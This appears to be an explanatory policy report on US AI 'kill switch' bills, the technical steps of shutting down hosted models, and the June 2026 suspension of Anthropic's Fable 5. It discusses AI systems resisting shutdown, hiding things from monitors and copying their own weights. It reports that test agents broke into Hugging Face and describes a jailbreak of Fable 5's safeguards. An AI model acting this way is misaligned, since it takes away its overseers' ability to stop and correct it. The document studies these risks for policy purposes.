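# Whether a legal duty to be able to shut down advanced AI would work in practice

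## What shutting down an AI system involves

Shutting down an artificial intelligence (AI) system means stopping the computers that run it, or cutting it off from the people and programs through which it acts. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, which would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical means to stop their systems. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That month a panel of experts advising California's governor recommended that developers, the organisations that train AI models, demonstrate that they can shut down large systems in an emergency. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026)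 lists this among about a dozen proposals.

A shutdown mandate is a legal duty requiring a company to maintain a working ability to stop its AI system, whether or not anyone ever uses that ability. A stop order is a decision by the company or a government that a particular system must now stop or run under restrictions. A company can comply with the mandate for years and still fail to carry out a stop order, because a switch that works on the company's own machines may not stop the copy causing the problem if that copy is running elsewhere.

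### One model in several places

Suppose a developer trains a model for general office work. According to a committee of the California State Assembly, training exposes the system to data and adjusts its weights to reduce the gap between its predictions and the right answers. The result is a very large file containing those weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes weights as the billions of numbers that make up a model, and notes that anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy.

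The file does nothing while it is stored on a disk. To use it, somebody has to load it onto chips and feed it inputs, which is called inference. Each running copy is called an instance. The developer in this example runs 3,000 instances in three data centres on three continents, and if one loses power, the other two take over its customers. This redundancy is ordinary good engineering, and it is also why a strong AI system has no single plug to pull, as Axios notes in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

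Customers reach these instances through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which their software sends text and gets text back. The weights stay on the developer's servers. Under a deal with the developer, a cloud company also holds its own copy of the weights and sells access from its own buildings. One of its customers, a freight firm, has built an agent, which is a program that calls the model repeatedly and passes the answers to tools, in this case the firm's booking system, email account and payment system. The agent can work through a night's delayed shipments with nobody watching.

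A host is whoever runs the model on its own computers, so this example has two hosts, the developer and the cloud company. The freight firm is not a host, but it holds the agent's program, the passwords and the half-finished work. If the developer also published the weights for download, making this an open-weight model, there could be thousands of hosts, most of them unknown to the developer. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, separates these cases in a draft statute by making a model's "distribution mode" a defined legal term that lists hosted inference and open-weights release separately.

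### Six things "shutdown" can mean

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches, but that some things remain unclear, including what the switch would shut off. Shutting down an AI system can mean at least six different acts, and in the freight example each leaves something running or recoverable.

The smallest kind of shutdown ends one agent's task. The freight firm sees that its agent is cancelling bookings it should have moved, and kills the program. Some commercial products do this. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Many firms seem to have nothing comparable. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance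 professionals in which 79% lacked a tested way to stop an active agent in real time. (Kiteworks, which ran the survey, sells software in this area, so the figure deserves some caution.) After the stop, all the instances of the model keep serving everyone else. The forty bookings the agent cancelled also stay cancelled. Until somebody rebooks them, the firm has not reached a safe state, in which the stopped system and whatever depends on it do no further harm.

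Only a company that hosts the model can cut off a user. If the cloud company closes the freight firm's account, the agent's next call to the model fails and its work stalls. But the same people could open an account with the developer the next morning. The House bill would require companies to be able to suspend a "use pattern" as well as an account, which might catch the same behaviour under a new name.

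The next step is for the developer to stop all inference. Staff unload the model in all three data centres, much as Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in June 2026 within hours of a government letter. Everyone who used the developer's API loses access to the model. The freight agent keeps working because its model never ran on the developer's machines. The developer also still has the weights and can load them again at any time.

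Most people probably picture stopping every copy of a system, wherever it is, when they hear "kill switch". That also requires action from the cloud company and anyone else who has the file, including anyone who stole it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider shutdown relatively straightforward while a system remains inside data centres, but they are unsure that it is technically feasible once copies have spread widely across personal computers. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." Stopping every running instance would still leave copies of the file on disks.

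Halting training stops work on the next model but does not affect the existing one. Barnett and colleagues treat restricting training, inference and post-training (the further training that adapts a finished model) as three capacities that a government would need separately. If the dangerous system already exists, they argue, controls on training matter less and the focus should shift to controls on inference. Developers also save partial versions during training, so a halted run can usually resume from the last one. California's panel seems to have recognised the difference between halting training and restricting existing systems. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, reports that the panel wants companies to work with cloud providers to prepare separate procedures for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access.

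In the example, deleting the weights removes the developer's copy but leaves the cloud company's copy and any forgotten backups. The developer would also still have the data, code and staff to train something similar. Deletion would violate the House bill, which requires a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the weights and the telemetry (the records of what the system did). Preserving them would help investigators find out what went wrong, and it makes a shutdown under the bill reversible by design.

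The bill lists "stop inference" and "shut down" as separate capabilities but defines neither, so a company could reasonably ask what the second adds to the first. Usage also varies outside the bill. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) treats full shutdown as the last item on a scale that starts with partial measures such as restrictions on particular users. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls full shutdown a relatively extreme step that could badly disrupt the services built on a model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "Off Switch" more broadly, for the technical, legal and institutional means by which the whole world could halt the development of the most advanced AI, which no single company could put in place.

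### The operator's switch and the model's disposition

A technician can stop the freight agent by cutting the power to the machine that runs it, which works regardless of what the agent would have done next. A dispatcher can instead type "stop what you are doing" into the agent's chat window, but that works only if the agent treats the message as a reason to stop.

An off switch in the strict sense is the technician's kind. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a paper that proposes a test for such devices, takes the idea from industrial machinery, where an emergency-stop button belongs to the surroundings of a process and owes nothing to the process itself. Corrigibility is what the dispatcher relies on. It is a property of the model: a corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown, and does not try to prevent or provoke them. (Several researchers have tried to state this mathematically.)

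In practice, people easily confuse shutdown steps that act on computers with those that rely on the model complying, as the same paper shows. Its "internal" switches alter the agent itself and need privileged access to the model, while the "external" ones work only if they induce corrigibility in the agent. A device called a "kill switch" can therefore still depend on how the model responds. Anyone assessing a company's shutdown plan would want to know which kind each step is.

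Corrigibility matters even when the operator has a good switch. Cutting the power works on an uncooperative model if the model is still only on that machine and somebody has decided to cut it. An incorrigible system would do its damage before then. The "covered incidents" in the House bill include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a system's gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The first disables the switch, the second delays the decision to use it, and the third could put a copy somewhere the switch does not reach.

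### Four questions about any stop

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that confidence in off switches assumes that someone will identify the danger in time, that the danger sits in components people can reach, and that interrupting it will not create a greater hazard. They accept that these assumptions often hold, particularly for a model on known infrastructure. Their analysis, together with the problem of corrigibility, raises four questions about any proposed shutdown.

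Reach is whether the order covers every copy that matters. In the freight example, an order addressed only to the developer lacks reach because the agent depends on the cloud company.

Whether a shutdown comes soon enough depends on how long it takes to notice a problem, decide to stop the system, and carry out the stop. Say the agent starts cancelling bookings at two in the morning. The night staff read the log at six, the manager who can authorise a stop arrives at nine, and the technician needs five minutes. The total is seven hours and five minutes. A mandate that made the switch twice as fast would save two and a half minutes. Sienicki and Sienicki note that automated limits can act on warning signs before anyone understands the cause, which can shorten the time to notice and decide but cause some false alarms.

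Shutting down a system depends on someone being willing to order it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations that keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but find it harder and harder to do so because they have no workable alternative. The freight firm, for example, may let a misbehaving agent run until noon if it dismissed its night dispatchers last year. The developer faces similar pressure because its customers and shareholders lose money for every hour the model is down.

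Shutting down an AI system requires acceptance, which means that the system does not prevent the stop from working. For most software, this is not in question. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop an AI system designed to evade them.

A stop fails if any of its four parts fails. Excellent reach does not help if nobody gives the order. If, for illustration, each part had a 90% chance of going well and the chances were independent, the stop would work about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The real chances are surely not independent, since a reluctant company also decides slowly, so the figure only illustrates why a shutdown plan should not be judged by its best part.

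### When a switch is technically meaningful

Critics of shutdown laws often say that a kill switch is meaningless, and supporters reply that companies plainly can turn their models off. Both can be right, because they tend to have different cases in mind. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* calls a legal switch without the technical infrastructure behind it "a declaration rather than a control". Even with that infrastructure, a switch is technically meaningful only if using it would stop the particular system from doing the particular harm. In the freight example, that is true for some harms and not for others.

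| Threat | Narrowest stop that meets it | What would defeat that stop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an instruction and cancels bookings | Ending the agent's task | Nobody notices until the lorries fail to arrive |
| A criminal uses an account to write fraudulent emails | Cutting off the user | A second account under another name |
| A flaw lets any user obtain help with a cyberattack | Stopping inference at both hosts | Another company's model gives the same help |
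| A thief copies the weights | Finding and stopping the thief's copy | The thief runs it beyond the reach of any cooperating authority |

The third row is easy to overlook because the switch works but the threat continues. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado would therefore require the government to show, before it restricts an American closed-weight model, that the same capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems. That seems a lot to ask in an emergency, when the comparison takes time, but it is the right test of whether a restriction would help. She also holds that authority to switch models off applies fully only where a vendor hosts the model and keeps its weights closed. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so she would have any required evaluation take place before then.

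## What shutdown laws and bills require

No federal law in the United States yet requires AI companies to be able to shut down their models. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, described this as a gap when Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Three bills in Congress would fill part of that gap. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to have a shutdown capability and let the government issue stop orders. The FRONTIER Act would also allow stop orders, but it doesn't expressly require the capability. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require the capability without giving the government any power to order a shutdown.

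### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives bill, H.R. 9917, directs the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to issue a rule within 90 days. That rule, rather than the bill itself, would oblige companies to build a switch.

The rule would have to require a company to be able to do four things: stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky, and shut the system down. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), a press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes a slightly different duty, to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". Throttling (slowing a system, for example by limiting its computing power) is instead in a separate list of partial measures, which the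 Secretary must consider requiring but may leave out. Neither list mentions training, although a broad reading of "compute allocation" could perhaps cover it.

The bill sets no time limit for a shutdown, though the Secretary could set one in the rule. Under a literal reading, a company that needed three days to unload its model from every data centre would still be able to shut it down. The bill does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown, and the agency's shutdown standards, due 180 days after enactment, would be voluntary.

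Who has these duties depends mainly on two thresholds. Developing the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at the prevailing U.S. price of cloud computing, and the company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The company must also run the system, or a product that contains it, and offer it to third parties.

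Because the computing test is set in dollars, the amount of computing needed to meet it depends on the price of chips. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then $100 million buys about 33 million hours, or 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the rent fell to $1.50, the same money would buy 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A model already trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations would then no longer be covered, at least if "prevailing" means the price on the day somebody checks. The Secretary could prevent this, since the bill provides for new definitions every year.

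The revenue test has odder results. In the freight example, the cloud company that sells access to the model from its own copy of the weights would have its own duty if it earned $500 million from the model but not if it earned $400 million, though the copy is equally dangerous either way. The freight firm has no duty, whatever its size, because it does not offer the model to anyone else. A laboratory that trains a very expensive model but sells nothing also has no duty under this test.

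#### When the government could order a stop

The Secretary may issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
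- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The minimum harm requirement applies only to unintended conduct. The Secretary could therefore act against a system that had hidden something from its monitors even if it had not yet hurt anyone, but could not act on a forecast alone. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is a long time if the incident is still going on. The Secretary could act sooner if information came from another source.

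Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must, "as soon as practicable", preserve the weights and telemetry, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The government would verify this by audit, inspection or other forensic review. A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary and must keep obeying in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, so a developer might have to guard a preserved copy of a dangerous model for years.

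The penalties are up to $2 million a day for breaking the standing rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking an order or the duties attached to it. However, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That exception seems reasonable for a missing log file, but it is harder to defend if the company learns on the day the order arrives that its switch does not work. The Secretary could argue that disobeying an order is more than a technical defect, but the clause applies to the whole section, including orders.

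### Two bills that each have half

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a rival bill in the U.S. House of Representatives from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Most of it concerns safety plans, audits and incident reports. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. The Secretary could halt a training run or stop a company's staff from using an unreleased model.

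Before acting under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as helping with a weapon in ways not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The harm must be much larger than under the AI Kill Switch Act, but it need not have happened yet. If a test suggested that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the Secretary of Commerce might be able to act, while the Secretary of Homeland Security, who acts under the AI Kill Switch Act, would probably have to wait. If a system concealed something minor from its monitor, the Secretary of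 Homeland Security might be able to act, but the Secretary of Commerce probably could not.

The FRONTIER Act also sets out how a stop ends. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lapses after 45 days at most. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger leaves no time. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Every order must include a timeline for compliance and the conditions for lifting it. Orders also bind anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with the developer in the restricted activity, which might well include a cloud company selling access to the same model. By default, orders also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

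The largest developers would have to retain independent verification organisations, which could warn of a danger. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), such an organisation must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

Section 8 does not require developers to prepare for any of this. Elsewhere, the bill requires large developers to publish plans for responding to serious safety incidents. Developers also have reason to prepare because violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison. But the published plans may not include a working way to stop every instance, and the bill does not expressly require one.

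Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, left the government out of the decision to use a kill switch. He told the Senate that any advanced model sold in the United States "has got to have a kill switch" and that companies would remain responsible for using it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The switch would slow or halt a laboratory's own agents, according to The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’*. Under the requirement as he described it, a company that built an effective switch but refused to use it would apparently still have complied.

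| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Emergency Button Act, as Kennedy described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing duty to be able to stop | Yes, through a federal rule | None expressly | Yes, for advanced models sold in the U.S. |
| Who decides on a stop | The Secretary of Homeland Security can order one | The Secretary of Commerce can order one | The company |
| What must come first | A covered incident that has already occurred | A present or impending catastrophic risk | The company's own judgement |
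| What the stop can reach | Inference, user access or the whole system | Training, deployment and internal use | The company's own agents |
| How long it lasts | No limit stated | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | As long as the company chooses |

The two House bills would conflict if Congress passed both as they stand. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. The AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to it. Homeland Security could argue that its orders under that Act respond to a past incident rather than an imminent risk, but the two would often overlap, and a developer would have good reason to challenge the orders in court. Congress could resolve the conflict by adding an express reference to section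 8 to the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Similar rules elsewhere

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was broader. It would have required developers, before they started to train a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" covering training as well as the models and derivatives they controlled. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but it calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies voluntarily committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, which is different from being able to stop one already running. A British amendment of 2026 addresses shutdown through data centres, which matters most when the company running a model did not train it.

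### Would the Act have applied to the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Roll Call reports that the agent responsible combined GPT with an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI said the breach happened "during an internal evaluation" that measured models' abilities by prompting them to attempt advanced attacks.

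The introduction copy of Lieu and Moran's bill has a drafting stamp of 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Its wording is therefore poor evidence of how the sponsors meant the bill to apply to this case, even though they introduced it two days after the disclosure and Broadband Breakfast treats the breach as the event that prompted it.

OpenAI would almost certainly have been a covered company, since it sells access to its models and earns far more than $500 million a year from them. Two other phrases cause the difficulty.

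A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. On the narrow reading, OpenAI was running a structured test that prompted the models to attack, so anything they did during it is exempt. The definition of loss of control also contains this exclusion, so it is less likely to be a drafting mistake.

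The broad reading depends on the word "outside". The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's own systems were not part of one. A test may have started the attack, but the break-in happened outside it. The broad reading also fits the exclusion's probable purpose, which is to let developers provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory, as they need to, without filing a federal report every time they succeed. That purpose does not apply when the victim is a real company. The broad reading is weaker if the attack counts as "other structured testing", which the bill does not define and which might not need a controlled environment.

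The other difficulty is that one of the models was unreleased. A covered company must make "such technology" available to third parties and earn its revenue from "such technology". Broadband Breakfast takes this to mean that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders, which would exclude an unreleased model. The wording could also mean that the sales test determines which companies are covered, and that a covered company then has duties for every system that cost enough to qualify. The definition of the technology mentions only the cost of computing, and the shutdown duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity" without mentioning release. Even on Broadband Breakfast's reading, an order might have applied to the GPT model in the combination if OpenAI was already selling it.

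The broad reading seems better on both points, but OpenAI's lawyers would have had a respectable argument on each and would have needed to win only one. Congress could settle both points by amending the Act to say that the testing exclusion ends when a system affects anyone outside the test, and that a covered company's duties extend to models it uses internally. Under the Act, an order could have come only after the agents had done something that counted as an incident. The standing duty might have helped earlier if complying with it had given OpenAI a faster way to stop its own test.

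Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act avoids both disputes because it covers development and internal use and has no general exemption for testing. The Secretary of Commerce would instead have had to show a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. One break-in might not be enough to show that, but it would be evidence of what the same models could do next. Kennedy's requirement, which he described as applying to models that companies sell, would fit an unreleased model poorly.

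### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of the three is law. Kennedy's bill stalled on 16 September, when he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy refused. Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary, as The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* recounts.

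The AI Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its prospects improved somewhat on 18 November, when House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. He wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast. Without one, the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows the FRONTIER Act before two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology. It has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its sponsors are still arguing over state law. The version introduced in July would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Under a summary that Trahan issued on 19 November, more protective state laws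 would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Revised bill text had not followed by late November. A state duty to maintain an off switch does not obviously fall within any of the three areas in the July version. California could perhaps adopt one even under that version, but might be unable to require audits to check that the switch worked.

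Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A Republican president can veto what they pass, and Crowell & Moring expect divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Some competing proposals go well beyond requiring a shutdown switch. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. One criterion in their definition of superintelligence is the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

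## Stopping a model that its developer hosts

A model that runs only on its developer's own servers is the easiest kind to stop. Its users have no copy of the weights, so the developer can disconnect them from the data centre. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes this as the simplest kind of kill switch. Anthropic withdrew two of its Claude models this way in June 2026. Stopping a model completely takes more work, because some of its tasks run without a user waiting for the answer.

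### The steps and their order

Leaving aside its cloud partner, the developer in the freight example runs 3,000 instances in three data centres. When a customer's software sends a request, a gateway checks the customer's key and the name of the model. A router then passes the request to an instance with spare capacity, which writes the answer piece by piece. Another program, the controller, keeps the number of instances in each data centre at a target, such as 1,000. If a machine fails, the controller starts a replacement.

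The developer should begin by refusing new requests. For ordinary customers, one rule at each gateway that rejects any request naming the model is enough. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a related system that the company announced in November 2026 for its research computers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that each research job registers with a central service and receives an identifying number. Before fulfilling a job's request, the software running the model checks whether the job may continue. Once a person or a monitoring system marks the job as stopped, the next check fails and the job gets no more output.

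This can take up to 35 seconds because the system caches permissions, reusing a recent approval for a short time to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero, which would help, but people take much longer to act. Axios reports that under OpenAI's new procedure for alerts about its agents, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

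OpenAI also designed Control Room so that model output stops if the central service goes down. Engineers running a commercial service would often let output continue, because otherwise one fault in the permission system could cut off every customer. A developer has to accept some accidental shutdowns if it wants a dependable way to stop the model.

Refusing new requests does not stop requests that instances have already accepted, so staff also have to end running sessions. This hardly matters for a short chat answer. An agent may work for hours, but the gateway will refuse its next call to the model. The agent's own program keeps running, however, as a stopped job's code does under Control Room. If the agent has already started a small program that sends 10,000 emails from a list, that program will continue to the end of the list because it needs nothing more from the model.

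Revoking keys stops the leftover program from using other services. Cancelling a customer's key to the developer's API would cut the customer off from all the developer's models, so the gateway rule is usually better for stopping just one. The more important keys are those the agent uses elsewhere, for email, payments and file storage. Without its email password, for example, the program cannot send its next message. The developer can revoke only the keys it controls, so customers have to revoke the rest.

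Next, staff take down the serving processes in every region. They need to set the controller's target number of instances to zero before they shut the instances down. Otherwise, the controller registers the shutdowns as failures and starts replacing the instances.

Some work starts on a timer or waits in a queue, such as an insurer's nightly summary of claims or a test that an employee left running over the weekend. Internal jobs may not pass through the customer gateway at all. Staff can disable these jobs one by one if they have a complete list. They can also switch off something that all the agents depend on, which requires no list but interrupts harmless work too. OpenAI used this method on 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that supplied containers (isolated workspaces for running programs) for training, and brought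 it back with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

Finally, staff have to confirm that nothing restarts, which is harder than it sounds.

### Why redundancy gets in the way

Like the router and the controller, much of the other software that keeps a hosted service running through failures cannot distinguish a failure from a deliberate stop. A deployment system may restore the last approved configuration overnight, and a machine that was under repair during the stop may come back with its old settings.

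Suppose staff remove the model from two data centres but the command to the third fails. The router then sends every customer to the third, as it is meant to do in an outage. Customers may notice slower answers, but a dashboard that measures only whether the service works will show no problem, so the incomplete stop stays hidden.

To find the missed site, staff can send a test request directly to each data centre, bypassing the router. They can also search the usage records for any output from the model after the cut-off time. Both checks can miss a process that serves no customers and leaves no ordinary usage records. To find such a process, staff need an inventory of their chips to compare what each chip should be doing with its memory use and power draw. They also need to repeat the checks some hours later.

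How much a missed instance matters depends on why the developer is stopping the model and what that instance is doing. If the stop command works on 99.9% of 3,000 instances, three keep running. When the aim is to withdraw a product, three instances that no customer can reach mostly waste electricity. But the stop has failed if one of them is running an agent with its own tools and passwords.

### The evening of 12 June 2026

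Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

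On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those who work for the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time and that the company would disable both models for all customers.

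Outside records cover the rest of the evening. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026) reproduces the notice from Anthropic's status page. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud company that sells access to the models. The most useful record is Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which includes the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until the model stopped responding.

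| Eastern time | Since the letter | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | 0 | Anthropic receives the directive |
| 8:50 pm | 3 h 29 min | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01 pm | 3 h 40 min | Willison can still use Fable 5 on Anthropic's website and in its coding tool |
| 9:26 pm | 4 h 5 min | AWS reports that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| 9:58 pm | 4 h 37 min | Willison's script gets its last answer |
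| 9:59 pm | 4 h 38 min | The script's next request fails |

Willison's requests succeeded for an hour and eight minutes after Anthropic posted a status notice that it had suspended access. Anthropic may have cut off other customers or regions earlier. His log covers one customer using one route, so it cannot show when the last user lost access. The delay shows why an official enforcing a stop order should test the model as well as read the company's announcement.

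In the log, access changed from working to refused within about a minute, so applying the block to that customer was quick. Anthropic probably spent most of the preceding four and a half hours reading the letter, working out whom it covered, taking legal advice and preparing the change, though it has not published a breakdown. If so, an agreed procedure for handling such a letter might have saved hours, while a faster technical switch would have saved very little time.

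Willison's script received a "not found" error with a message recommending another model, Opus 4.8. A customer would expect this error from a block at the gateway, the first step of the procedure. It doesn't show whether Anthropic also unloaded the model from its chips. Anthropic probably ran some instances during the suspension, because it developed a new safeguard, measured how well it worked against the reported technique, and had government researchers test it. Running those instances would be compatible with an order restricting who may use a model, but not with an order to stop every instance.

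Outsiders could at least check that the model stayed unavailable. thinkBOLD's *Claude Fable 5 Status* describes a monitor that tested the model every five minutes, through Anthropic's API and through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models. Status labels were less reliable than such tests. Netlify, another company that passes requests on to Anthropic, reported on 13 June that calls to Fable 5 were failing. It marked the incident "resolved" two days later, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), although the model did not return until July.

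### How the models came back

The government allowed a partial return on 26 June. This restored Mythos 5 to over 100 U.S. companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, after more than 18 days. Customers of the large cloud platforms waited somewhat longer.

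Anthropic restored Fable 5 with an extra classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The company could make this fix because stopping the model had left its weights intact. It could restore access to users in groups because the gateway controls access separately from the model.

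### Why the stop was wider than the order

The directive covered foreign nationals, but American customers lost access too. Anthropic explains that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address gives only a rough location, so filtering by address would have let through a French engineer in Chicago and blocked an American in Paris. Since a single mistake could have violated the order, cutting off every customer was the safe way to comply.

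The order could have been much narrower. An export control on the weights alone would not have reached ordinary users, as Rozenshtein points out, although it would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees.

The partial return was easier to administer because it went to particular organisations, which a developer can match to accounts. It would help officials who want a narrow stop to ask beforehand which groups the developer can distinguish, since it will probably have to cut off all the groups it can't tell apart. They could instead require developers to collect the missing information in advance. For nationality, that would have meant checking the identity documents of a user base that Anthropic puts in the hundreds of millions, which seems a heavy burden for the sake of carrying out one kind of order.

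Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that night that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed on. Developers can shut down some models and leave others running when each model has its own instances and its own name at the gateway. But an order that named only Fable 5 would have left the same underlying model running as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. A stop order aimed at a dangerous capability should therefore cover every product built on the same weights, as the June directive did.

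Four minutes after Willison's first failed request, Anthropic reported elevated errors on Opus 4.8, according to a status log from IsDown (2026). This could easily be a coincidence, since the log lists errors on at least one Claude model on most days that week. Customers moving from Fable 5 might have overloaded Opus 4.8, but the log doesn't list a cause.

Whether the suspension made anyone safer is disputed. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including other companies' GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If so, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, who described the flaw as far more serious and said it could make a cyber weapon operable. The suspension did succeed in withdrawing the model,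 whoever was right about the danger.

### A cooperative developer and a passive model

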